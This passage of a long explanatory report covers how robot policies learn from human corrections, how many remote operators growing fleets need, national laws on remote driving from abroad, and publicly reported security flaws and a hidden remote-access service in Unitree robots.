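5. The developers repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in testing.

Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on T, the limit is now

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is at most 5. With an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 0.5 over 100 steps and 1 over 200, compared with limits of 10 and 40 for plain copying.

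The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a can rolls under the shelving where the arm can't reach it, that one error can spoil the rest of the task, u grows with T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The proof also assumes that some policy can copy the expert well in all the situations collected, and that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for today's neural networks. The proof therefore explains why corrections should help, but doesn't guarantee it for a particular robot.

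Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. Plain copying did not improve with more laps of demonstrations, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained by plain copying often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, had always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

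### When the person takes over

The original DAgger is awkward for people because they have to give the right action without full control of the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people need to feel the effect of their own actions. If control keeps switching between person and policy, the machine seems to lag and the person's corrections get worse.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the machine, takes over when it gets into danger, and keeps full control until it is safe again. Only these recoveries go into the new training data. A shop-robot rescue is similar, although the operator usually takes over after the failure.

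Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the policies started from 10,000 recorded human actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the final test, the policy trained only by copying hit one simulated car and left the road six times. The DAgger policy hit one car and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The test was too short to be statistically convincing.

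HG-DAgger suits only tasks where a person can spot danger and react quickly, and a long-distance link makes that harder. It also requires someone to watch each robot constantly, so it cannot reduce the number of operators much by itself.

### When the robot asks

Alternatively, the robot can ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two tests to decide when. The first test is for novelty. Software trains several versions of the policy on different samples of the data, and if they disagree about what to do, the situation is probably unfamiliar. The second is for risk, an estimate of how likely the robot is to fail from its current position. Risk matters because a robot can be in a familiar place, such as just above a tight hole, and still need help. The developers set a budget, such as asking in 1% of steps, and the software sets its thresholds to match.

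In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 57 with HG-DAgger and 24 with plain copying. Leaving out either of ThriftyDAgger's tests cut its successes to 49. However, people supplied about 44 actions per successful training attempt with ThriftyDAgger and only 20 with HG-DAgger, so part of its advantage over HG-DAgger may come from having more human data.

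In a user study more relevant to employers, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory game until the software alerted them that a robot needed help, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots the whole time, and the average was 5.1. On a real surgical robot that threaded a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to mean much.

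With a large fleet, several robots may need help at once. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, simulated 100 robots that shared ten supervisors. Their preferred method helps stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training it does something less obvious and leaves stuck robots idle, because a weak policy would soon get stuck again and the supervisors' time is better spent teaching. They measured the result as

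return on human effort = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + human time)

where the reward counts completed tasks. The method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

The simulated supervisors were trained programs that switched instantly between robots and had no network delay. When two people helped four real robot arms push a cube, partly over the internet, the method outperformed the alternatives by only a small margin. People often chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, and that variety could trigger unnecessary requests for help.

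### Giving corrections more weight

Recordings from a working robot contain mostly routine movements, some corrections, and some mistakes that a policy shouldn't copy. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe a system called Sirius that gives each kind of example its own weight:

weight = desired share of training ÷ actual share of the data

Sirius weights operators' corrections so that they make up half of the training. If corrections are 10% of the data, each one gets five times its original weight. Sirius gives zero weight to the robot's actions in the two seconds before a takeover, roughly the operator's reaction time, because the operator had probably already seen something going wrong. The link between Manila and Tokyo would add about 0.2 seconds to that reaction time, so distance should matter little for this step.

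Over three rounds of work and retraining, a real robot arm learned to fit gears onto shafts and pack coffee pods. Its success rate without help showed a 27% gain over earlier methods, and people controlled a shrinking share of the recorded steps. In a simulated task, Liu and colleagues kept only the 500 recordings with the most human intervention, out of more than 3,000, and the policy did at least as well as with all of them. A shop robot's many hours of trouble-free restocking may therefore add much less to its training than the occasional human intervention.

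Each task had one operator, who had to watch the robot the whole time, so the operator's working hours stayed the same even as the robot needed less and less help. An employer saves on staff only when it can leave the robot unwatched.

### Reinforcement learning with corrections

A policy that only copies operators is unlikely to work faster than they do, which is a serious limit when they do chores at about an eighth of normal speed. Reinforcement learning can overcome this limit by having the robot try variations and strengthening the choices that lead to a reward, such as finishing the task. Random attempts on a real robot take too long, so a person's corrections steer it towards useful ones.

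*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called HIL-SERL. A person first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure, and software learns from camera images to tell them apart. After 20 to 30 demonstrations, the robot practises while the person corrects it, often at first and less as it improves. The table compares some of the results with those of behaviour cloning on the same number of human episodes.

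| Task | Training (hours) | Success, cloning | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, cloning (s) | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fit a car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
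| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

Twelve skills took about 24 hours of training, an average of two hours each. At the Manila rate of $1.70 an hour, supervision would cost about $3.40 per skill. That excludes pay for the engineers who set up the cameras and the people who put the parts back after each attempt. Each policy learned one job on one prepared bench.

Luo and colleagues also warn against frequent long interventions that carry the task through to success, because these can make the software overrate the robot's own choices and destabilise training. They found that the robot learned faster from brief, specific corrections. A paid operator who wants to get a shop robot working again would naturally finish the task for it, so good service may require different habits from this kind of training.

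### π∗0.6 and its successors

Physical Intelligence, the company that receives Telexistence's teleoperation recordings, has applied reinforcement learning to a general-purpose robot model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert operator ready to take over, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. A second model, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Software then scores each action by its advantage:

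advantage = reward over the next few steps + value afterwards − value now

Each step has a reward of −1, so a situation 100 steps from success has a value of −100. If the robot is 80 steps from success ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because it made 20 steps of progress in ten. RECAP labels each action positive or negative according to its advantage, but always labels human corrections positive. It trains the policy on both kinds of action. When the robot is working, the policy is instructed to take positive actions.

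The trained robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. Adding data from practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 attempts with operator interventions in each of two rounds. If each attempt with interventions took the full ten minutes allowed, operators supervised 60 hours per round. Output fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second.

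It is unclear how much of this came from the corrections. T-shirt folding became 50% more productive over two rounds without any corrections. In a separate test, a robot learned from practice alone to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and succeeded in 97% of attempts. Amin and colleagues say that corrections are unlikely to fix everything, because takeovers disrupt the task and do little to improve speed, and operators are inconsistent. Corrections help most when the robot makes large mistakes or needs a solution it would not find alone.

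Success rates were above 90% on most tasks, which is good for a robot but still leaves people with many failures to fix. A shop robot that failed with one drink in ten would need human help at least twice as often as Telexistence's robots do now.

Newer systems are more selective about human help. *ROVE* (2026) trains humanoids, which are so hard to control that an operator's correction may be hesitant or wrong. It learns which parts of a correction are worth copying, and its robots kept improving over repeated rounds. *BEE* (2026) measures how consistent corrections are in each direction of movement. If operators always lower the gripper by the same amount but vary in how far they move it sideways, the policy follows them closely on height and has more freedom sideways. BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts across three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two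 other methods given the same amount of practice data. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) builds its estimate of which actions are good around the operator's choices, and starts from only 20 demonstrations per task.

### Whether the human share falls in service

These experiments show that robots need less help as they practise a fixed task. Commercial fleets are harder to judge, because their work changes and their owners publish few figures.

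The published figures for shop robots show no fall in the human share. The share of work that needed human help was reportedly 2% around 2022 and 4% in 2025, but the two numbers may measure different things, so they don't show that the robots got worse. Telexistence and Physical Intelligence have not published intervention rates from before and after their partnership began.

The evidence on robotaxis is not much better, since all seven vehicle companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often people step in. In a letter to the federal road-safety regulator, his office argues that their refusal casts doubt on how autonomous the vehicles are.

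Staffing limits Waymo's human share, at least for remote assistance. With 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, at most 2.3% of the fleet could be receiving help at any moment. If about 23 cars are moving for each agent, the limit is about 4% of moving cars. In 2023 the head of Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service, said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. Neither company has published data that would show a trend.

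The longest public series instead counts how often a safety driver took over during Waymo's tests in California. According to the company's reports to the state, the average distance between takeovers rose from about 1,200 miles in the first report, for 2015, to 13,000 in 2019 and 30,000 in 2020. In 2021 it fell to about 8,000, as Waymo expanded its testing in San Francisco. The software was probably improving throughout, but harder driving conditions could outweigh several years of progress.

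For delivery robots and warehouse arms there are only isolated figures for robots per operator, which say nothing about a trend.

### Why progress may slow

Robots fail in a few common ways and many rare ones, a pattern known as a long tail. Corrections fix the common failures first because those failures produce the most examples. Suppose a policy needs 100 corrections to learn to handle each kind of failure, and each robot handles 1,000 drinks a day. The table shows how long it takes to collect those corrections.

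| How often the failure happens | One robot | 300 robots that share recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 drinks | 10 days | Under an hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 years | 3.3 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 274 years | 11 months |

A failure that affects one drink in a million hardly matters on its own, but 10,000 different failures that rare would together affect 1% of drinks. A big fleet has a large advantage because it encounters each rare failure more often. The estimate is pessimistic if a general-purpose model can learn to handle one rare failure from examples of similar ones.

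As a robot improves, it also receives fewer corrections to learn from. In the last round of Kelly and colleagues' experiment, the car needed so little help that they collected fewer examples than planned.

The failures that remain after training may take longer to fix than the ones it removes. Suppose that each day a group of robots needs 90 rescues lasting 20 seconds and ten lasting two minutes, a total of 50 minutes. If training removes nine-tenths of the 20-second rescues, the number of rescues falls by 81%, but the operators' time falls by only 54%.

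New failures also keep appearing as shops change their products and packaging and companies move into new cities. Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator How Often a Human Driver Intervenes* quotes WIRED as reporting that self-driving cars will encounter new situations indefinitely. The human share could still become very small, but a company that keeps expanding has no obvious date after which it can do without operators.

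### How many operators a growing fleet needs

The number of operators on duty is

operators = robots × human share of working time ÷ operator utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a shift that an operator spends helping robots. It has to stay well below 100% to keep queues short.

| Robots | Human share of time | Utilisation | Operators on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 67 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 60% | 67 |
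| 10,000 | 2% | 60% | 333 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 60% | 67 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 70% | 57 |

If a fleet doubles while its human share halves, it needs as many operators as before. The number of jobs falls only when the share falls faster than the fleet grows. The last row takes into account that a larger pool of operators can be busier without making robots wait longer. Covering each post day and night takes about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so 67 posts mean about 280 jobs.

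Astro's staff in Manila may have grown because the fleet grew faster than the robots improved, but nobody has published how many robots the office served in 2023.

The formula also shows why a company might stop trying to reduce the human share. Low wages make operators' corrections affordable, but they also reduce the savings from automating that work. An operator in Manila who serves 20 robots costs about 8.5 cents per robot per hour. Halving the human share would save about 4 cents of that, compared with 19 cents for an operator on Japan's minimum wage.

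## Laws on operating vehicles and robots from another country

Employers can save money by hiring operators abroad only where the law allows it. Germany requires anyone who drives a vehicle remotely on its public roads to be in the country. A bill in the US Congress would similarly require remote staff for driverless lorries to be in the United States. Hardly any such rules apply to operating a robot arm remotely in a private building.

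### Why it matters where the driver sits

When a driver hits a cyclist, both are normally in the same country, so the police can question the driver, the licensing authority can withdraw the licence, and a court can make the insurer pay. If the driver works in a control centre abroad, the authorities in the cyclist's country have no direct power over the driver, and authorities in the driver's country may have little interest in the crash.

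The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023) describes how hard it would be to enforce British law against remote drivers abroad. The commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had heard that companies might run British vehicles from Estonia or Belarus, where drivers cost less. If a car swerved as though its driver were drunk, British police could not identify and breath-test the driver before the driver sobered up. They would need foreign help to gather evidence, and a prosecution would depend on extradition, which is slow, expensive and uncertain. A regulator could not inspect the control centre and might be unable to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Britain.

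### Britain's proposed ban

British law does not expressly require a driver to be inside the vehicle. Regulations from 1986 require the driver to have proper control and a full view of the road, and restrict leaving a vehicle unattended with the engine running. It is unclear how these rules apply to someone watching a screen. The commission concluded that this uncertainty may deter worthwhile projects but do little to stop a company willing to take high risks.

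Most respondents to the commission agreed that Britain should prohibit remote driving from abroad until an international agreement deals with enforcement. Ministers could act quickly by amending the 1986 regulations. A vehicle beyond its remote driver's line of sight would then need a safety driver on board, unless the company got an exemption by showing that its operation was safe. No company could get an exemption for drivers based abroad.

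In the longer term, the commission wants Parliament to make it a crime for someone in another country to remotely drive a vehicle on British roads. Police could stop and seize the vehicle, which may be the only part of the operation they can reach. Companies would need a licence, which would require them to conduct their operations within Great Britain. Inspectors could enter their control centres.

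The government does not appear to have adopted the ban. The Law Commission's project page, *Remote driving*, still said in August 2026 that the government would decide whether to accept the advice. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that run self-driving vehicles with nobody in charge on board, but it created neither the separate remote driving licence that the commission had proposed nor the offence of driving from abroad.

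### Germany's five-year trial

Germany has gone further with a remote driving ordinance that requires both the remote driver and the control equipment to be physically in Germany. The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) covers cars, buses and lorries on public roads. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030.

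Drivers must be at least 21 and have held a licence from the EU, the wider European Economic Area or Switzerland for three years without a break. They need special training and must meet the health standards for people who drive passengers. They may drive only one vehicle at a time, so a company cannot spread a driver's wage over several moving vehicles.

The remote driver must also be an employee of the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it. *Germany*, a commentary on the ordinance by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that this excludes outside service providers. A German car-sharing company could not hire remote drivers through a staffing firm, the way Telexistence does for its shop robots, even if the drivers worked in Berlin.

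The ordinance limits latency to 0.2 seconds. This is a round-trip figure that adds the time from camera to screen to the time a command takes to reach the car's steering or brakes, but leaves out the reactions of the driver and the car. If latency rises above the limit, the driver must slow down so that the car travels no farther during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds:

adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ latency in seconds

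A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour must slow to 40 if the latency is 0.25 seconds. At 40, it covers about 2.8 metres during the delay, the same distance as at 50 with a delay of 0.2 seconds. According to Bird & Bird, no remotely driven vehicle may exceed 80 kilometres per hour.

The latency limit would not by itself keep foreign drivers out. In the earlier delay budget for shop robots, the camera, display, video software and 5G links took about 105 milliseconds (ms). That would leave 95 ms for the fibre, enough in principle for a control centre 9,500 kilometres away. Real links are often slower, but Warsaw is about 500 kilometres from Berlin, which adds about 5 ms of fibre delay to the round trip. A driver in Warsaw could also hold the right licence. However, the location rule excludes this driver, because it keeps drivers within reach of the German authorities.

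Some problems remain even when the driver is in Germany. The ordinance treats the remote driver as the vehicle's driver, and German law requires a driver to put out a warning triangle after a breakdown, secure the load and wait at the scene of an accident. According to Bird & Bird, the ordinance does not adapt these duties for someone in an office. In October 2024, the conference of transport ministers also objected that the ordinance's legal basis, a clause allowing temporary exceptions for experiments, was unsuitable.

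Each vehicle keeper must arrange an independent study of the effects on traffic safety and on the remote drivers, with a final report after three years, so the first final reports should appear around the end of 2028 at the earliest. The reports will contain no direct evidence about driving from abroad, because the trial does not allow it.

### Is advice a kind of driving?

In the United States, the dispute is mainly about people who advise self-driving cars. It became prominent on 4 February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey questioned Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, at a Senate hearing. According to Markey's office (2026), Peña revealed that some of the staff who assist Waymo's cars are based overseas.

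Twelve days later, Representative Buddy Carter asked the transport secretary to investigate. In his letter (Rep. Buddy Carter's office, 2026), he warned that foreign staff are outside US jurisdiction and may not understand English, American road signs or traffic law. He also argued that they would not face the consequences of a reckless decision, and asked whether they could see or hear recordings of passengers' conversations.

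The point about language is weak in Waymo's case, because the company requires its agents to have upper-intermediate English and a clean driving record. Carter's example of the danger is a fatal crash in California, but the lorry driver involved was in the vehicle, so the crash is little evidence about remote staff. The point about jurisdiction is stronger and resembles the Law Commission's, but the commission was writing about drivers, and Waymo argues that its agents do not drive.

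Official definitions partly support this defence. A trucking bill from Rep. Fong's office (2025) describes remote assistance as giving a driverless vehicle "information or advice" to help it continue its trip. The Law Commission accepts the same distinction. In one of its examples, a car stops because it cannot identify an object in its lane. A person sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This person is an assistant because the car still chooses a safe path by itself.

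The commission defines a person as driving if they steer, brake, release a brake or accelerate, or if they watch the road, ready to intervene at once for safety. Tesla's remote staff are driving when they steer a stranded car. Waymo's American team would probably be driving too if it used its power to move a stopped car off a fast road.

The boundary is hard to draw in some cases. If a person tells a car to stop, and the car changes lane and pulls over by itself, the commission would not call this driving. If the same instruction makes the car brake where it is, the person is controlling its speed and is therefore driving. An operator's legal status could therefore depend on the car's software, even if the operator presses the same button in both cases.

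The school bus case shows why critics find the distinction unsatisfactory. The Waymo agent only answered a question from the car, much as in the example of the empty bag, so the agent was probably an assistant under the commission's definition. Waymo has a reasonable argument that its agents are not drivers, but the wrong answer still led the car to break the law near children.

The classification matters most in criminal law, where a driver is liable for much more than an assistant. To make it matter less elsewhere, the commission proposed a single licence for both kinds of work and compensation for crash victims in either case. Because the licences would require companies to operate within Great Britain, advisers like Waymo's would probably have to work there too.

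Markey's office said in March that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for remote assistants, whether or not they count as drivers. It would cover the assistants' location, qualifications and latency, and require companies to report on their work.

### The American bill on driverless lorries

A different bill, H.R. 8870 (the BUILD America 250 Act), contains the most detailed American proposal on where remote operators may be located. The five-year, $580 billion transport bill includes the first federal framework for driverless lorries. The House transport committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, as Peters, Fischer and Little report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Despite that title, the full House had not passed the bill.

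The bill would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers to be in the United States. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes wording that also allows them to be in US territories, so a company could apparently base them in Puerto Rico or Guam.

Much of the bill treats remote advice and remote driving alike, which avoids the dispute over the difference between them. According to *The BUILD America 250 Act*, an analysis by Sidley, another law firm, both remote assistants and remote drivers would need a licence to operate a commercial vehicle. Peters and colleagues say that time spent monitoring a lorry would also count towards the legal limit on driving hours. These rules would make advisers more expensive, wherever in the country they worked.

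The bill also provides for a panel that would recommend how existing trucking rules should apply to remote staff, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section*. Peters and colleagues write that the panel would consider limiting how many lorries each person can serve.

The bill covers vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, vehicles that carry many passengers and those that carry hazardous materials. Most robotaxis are outside its scope, so Waymo could keep its Philippine agents. The lorry companies would also have little to change. Aurora's remote specialists already work in Texas and Pennsylvania, and Bot Auto has chosen assistants based in the United States (Guthrie, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, 2026). The location rule would mainly prevent future offshoring. AVIA, the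 self-driving industry's trade association, supported the bill's trucking provisions despite the location rule.

The bill is unlikely to become law this year. In July, the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, delayed a House vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). Congress then extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December (Obando, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, 2026). By 6 November the full House had neither debated nor voted on the bill. With fewer than 20 working days left, Davis thought a vote was unlikely (*Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, 2026). The bill lapses if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January. Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead the committee next year, wants to use it as the starting point for a new bill.

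States can set their own rules in the meantime. Texas introduced licensing and emergency-response requirements for self-driving fleets after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The reported requirements do not cover where remote staff work. California's 2018 rules for tests without a driver on board required remote operators to hold the right class of driving licence. Sidley expects states to keep considerable freedom even if H.R. 8870 passes, because the bill would let the federal government override state rules only in limited circumstances.

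| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Work covered | Required location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Commission advice | Apparently not adopted | Remote driving on public roads; assistance under a related licence | Great Britain |
| German ordinance | In force until 30 November 2030 | Remote driving on public roads | Germany |
| H.R. 8870 | Approved by a House committee only | Remote driving, assistance and dispatch for driverless commercial vehicles | United States or its territories |
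| Markey's bill | Promised in March 2026 | Remote assistance for self-driving vehicles | Not yet published when promised |
| Texas rules | Introduced in 2026 | Self-driving fleets | None reported |

### Who pays for a crash

After a crash, the fault could lie with the remote driver, the driver's employer, the network provider, a hardware or software maker, or a hacker. Claimants' representatives told the Law Commission that an injured person should not have to find out who was at fault. If the connection fails and the car does not stop safely, each company could blame the others, and the victim might have to pay the legal costs of any company the court cleared.

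The commission therefore proposed compulsory insurance that pays without proof of fault, modelled on a 2018 British law for self-driving cars. The insurer compensates the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under the 2018 law, cover is unlimited for injury and was limited to £1.2 million for property damage when the commission wrote. The commission also wanted to protect individual drivers from responsibility for faults beyond their knowledge or control.

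Germany registers a remotely driven vehicle only if its insurance covers the remote driver's liability, though Bird & Bird expect further argument over who is liable for technical failures. H.R. 8870 would give the manufacturer most of a human driver's duties if the lorry can drive itself without a person ready to take over. Sidley concludes that the manufacturer would count as the driver for liability purposes.

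All of these measures let the victim claim from someone other than a remote operator, who might earn $300 a month. They could work even if the operator were abroad, as long as the insurer or manufacturer had assets in the victim's country. Compensation is therefore a weak reason to ban foreign operators. A better reason is that it is difficult to collect evidence, prosecute dangerous drivers and inspect control centres in another country.

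Japanese and EU law generally apply the law of the place where an injury happens. If an operator in Manila hit a Tokyo shop assistant with a robot arm, the assistant could normally claim compensation under Japanese law, most likely from the shop or the robot company.

### Robots in private buildings

The Law Commission notes that remote control is already common in warehouses, farms and mines, but its advice covers only public roads, as does the German ordinance. Someone operating a robot arm in a stockroom does not need a driving licence or an approved route.

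Machinery safety law applies to the arm, but it covers the machine's design and the safety of people nearby. European rules require a wirelessly controlled machine to stop if it loses the correct signal. The operator must also be able to check that nobody is in danger before starting the machine, or the machine must prevent a start while someone is in danger. Cameras and sensors may meet that requirement for an operator in another country. A new EU regulation that applies from January 2027 adds requirements for remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines, but it doesn't require the supervisor to be in a particular country.

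In Japan, employers must generally put a fence around a powerful industrial robot or show through a risk assessment that people can work near it safely. The United States has no federal workplace standard specifically for robots, although employers have a general duty to protect their staff. These rules can make a robot more expensive to install, but they apply equally whether the operator is in the next room or in Manila.

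Immigration law has even less effect, because it controls who enters a country. The operators in Manila never enter Japan, so they need no Japanese visa. Japanese shops can therefore use foreign labour without any change to the country's cautious immigration policy, but the workers gain no right to live in Japan, however long they operate robots there.

Labour law also depends mostly on where the worker is. Philippine law sets the operators' minimum wage, working hours and right to a safe workplace. Japan's much higher minimum wage covers only people who work in Japan. The Japanese government could try to set conditions on the shops or on Telexistence, but its labour inspectors could not simply visit the Manila office.

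Income tax usually works the same way. Under the model treaty of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, work counts as done where the worker is physically present, so the Philippines would normally tax the operators' wages. For company tax, however, the OECD's guidance says that a business run mainly through automatic equipment can have a taxable presence where the equipment stands. Telexistence's robots are in its home country, but a foreign company that ran its own robots in Tokyo might owe Japanese tax on the profits.

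### Surgery and homes

Medicine is the main exception to this lack of restrictions. American states generally require doctors to be licensed in the state where the patient is, even when treating them remotely. A Florida hospital could not lower its wage bill by hiring a surgeon abroad who had no Florida licence. The surgeon would still need that licence even if the Food and Drug Administration had given permission to test the surgical robot.

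The EU's 2011 directive on cross-border healthcare, by contrast, treats telemedicine as care provided in the doctor's country. It was written more for consultations than for operations, so it is uncertain whether this rule applies to remote surgery. The patient's country would still have an interest in who controlled instruments inside the patient's body.

Many of the cross-border operations probably avoided the problem through the choice of surgeon. In those controlled from Shanghai, for example, the surgeon was either the patient's own doctor or someone from the patient's country. Each patient also had a local team that the national authorities could question if anything went wrong.

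Household robots raise privacy questions similar to those Carter raised about robotaxis, because their cameras may show children, medicines or documents. Under EU data protection law, letting a company outside the EU view footage of identifiable people can count as a transfer of personal data. The European Commission has judged Japan's data protection adequate, but has not done so for the Philippines. A company could still use operators in the Philippines to control robots in European homes, but it would normally need contracts with approved privacy terms and would have to check that Philippine law did not undermine them.

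The United States has no general federal privacy law. A Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 restricts access from six countries, including China and Russia but not the Philippines, to large collections of certain sensitive data. American owners of a household robot therefore depend largely on state law and the maker's promises. 1X, for example, asks owners to approve each session.

A robot arm that packs boxes or sorts parts in a locked workshop works away from patients, residents and passengers. Its owner must still obey machinery, tax and trade-sanctions laws, but in most countries does not need government permission to let a foreign operator control it.

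## Hijacking, backdoors and other weaknesses of the remote link

A robot that takes commands over the internet may also accept them from an unauthorized person. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of security flaws in robots. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the first analysis covered 255 flaws specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network without logging in, and only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true number could be higher.

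### Points of trust

A remotely operated robot is only as secure as the people and equipment that can send it commands or change its software.

| Point of trust | Normal use | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's account | An operator logs in to control robots | Someone with a stolen password can do the same |
| Staffing firm | It decides who gets an account | A dishonest employee can misuse genuine access |
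| Cloud relay | A server passes video and commands between operator and robot | A server that does not check who may control which robot can expose a whole fleet |
| Maker's maintenance access | Engineers diagnose and repair robots remotely | Anyone who obtains the maker's key can use it |
| Robot's own radio | The owner sets up the robot by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi | Someone nearby can take control |
| Update channel | The maker installs new software | A false update can change what the robot does from then on |

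One product can be weak at several of these points. At the December 2025 congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, three researchers described flaws in the Bluetooth, long-range radio, video link and cloud management of robots from Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1 humanoid. None of the cases below involved a staffing firm, but such a firm's employees are hard to guard against because they need access to do their jobs.

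### The hidden service in Unitree's robot dog

Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service that started automatically when the dog was switched on. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), published by AHA!, a hackers' group in Austin, Texas, reports that anyone with a valid key could take complete control of the dog and reach other devices on its owner's network. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* adds that they could see through its cameras. CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* reports that all three versions of the Go1 had the service, including the $8,500 one for research institutions.

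The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the discovery on 21 March 2025. Unitree withdrew the key two days later, almost 16 months after receiving a first warning on Twitter. AHA! advised owners to disable the service anyway, because it would work again if Unitree issued another key. Unitree told Axios that its newer models had a more secure version and were unaffected (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025).

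Whether this was a backdoor depends on why Unitree installed it. A deliberate backdoor is hidden access that lets a maker bypass the owner's control. A careless maintenance channel gives the same access, but the maker built it for repairs or debugging and failed to disclose or protect it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the Go1 service intentional. The heise online article *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* describes it as an undocumented remote-maintenance service.

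The public evidence fits carelessness slightly better than a deliberate backdoor. The service was a commercial remote-access product running under its own name, and an owner who knew about it could switch it off. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer quoted in Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, says Unitree's dogs often shipped with developer tools such as remote login to make debugging easier, though a maintenance tool would also be good cover for a backdoor.

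Unitree's internal records could show who asked for the service and why. Connection logs could show whether anyone used it, and whether it was to repair customers' robot dogs or to watch the police forces and soldiers who owned some of them. Software that disguised its connections, or turned itself back on after an owner disabled it, would be strong evidence of a backdoor. Unitree does not appear to have published either the records or the logs.

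A backdoor poses the same immediate danger to the owner whether the maker was careless or dishonest. The motive matters more later, when a careless maker can learn to close such channels but a dishonest one may add another.

### Later flaws in Unitree robots

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of two Unitree robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. Someone within range could take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could in principle infect others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

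Makris asked whether Unitree was adding such flaws "on purpose" or through "sloppy development". This one looks sloppy, because it let in any stranger who knew how to use it, and a company that wanted secret access would presumably keep it for itself. That is not conclusive, because a flaw that looks accidental is easier to deny.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) found that a G1 sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes to outside servers every five minutes without telling its owner. The report covered the robot's battery, its orientation, the state of its joints and the software it was running. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) also lists sound and pictures among the data sent. *Cybersecurity AI* could not confirm this, though it did find sound and video streams inside the robot that software could have sent out.

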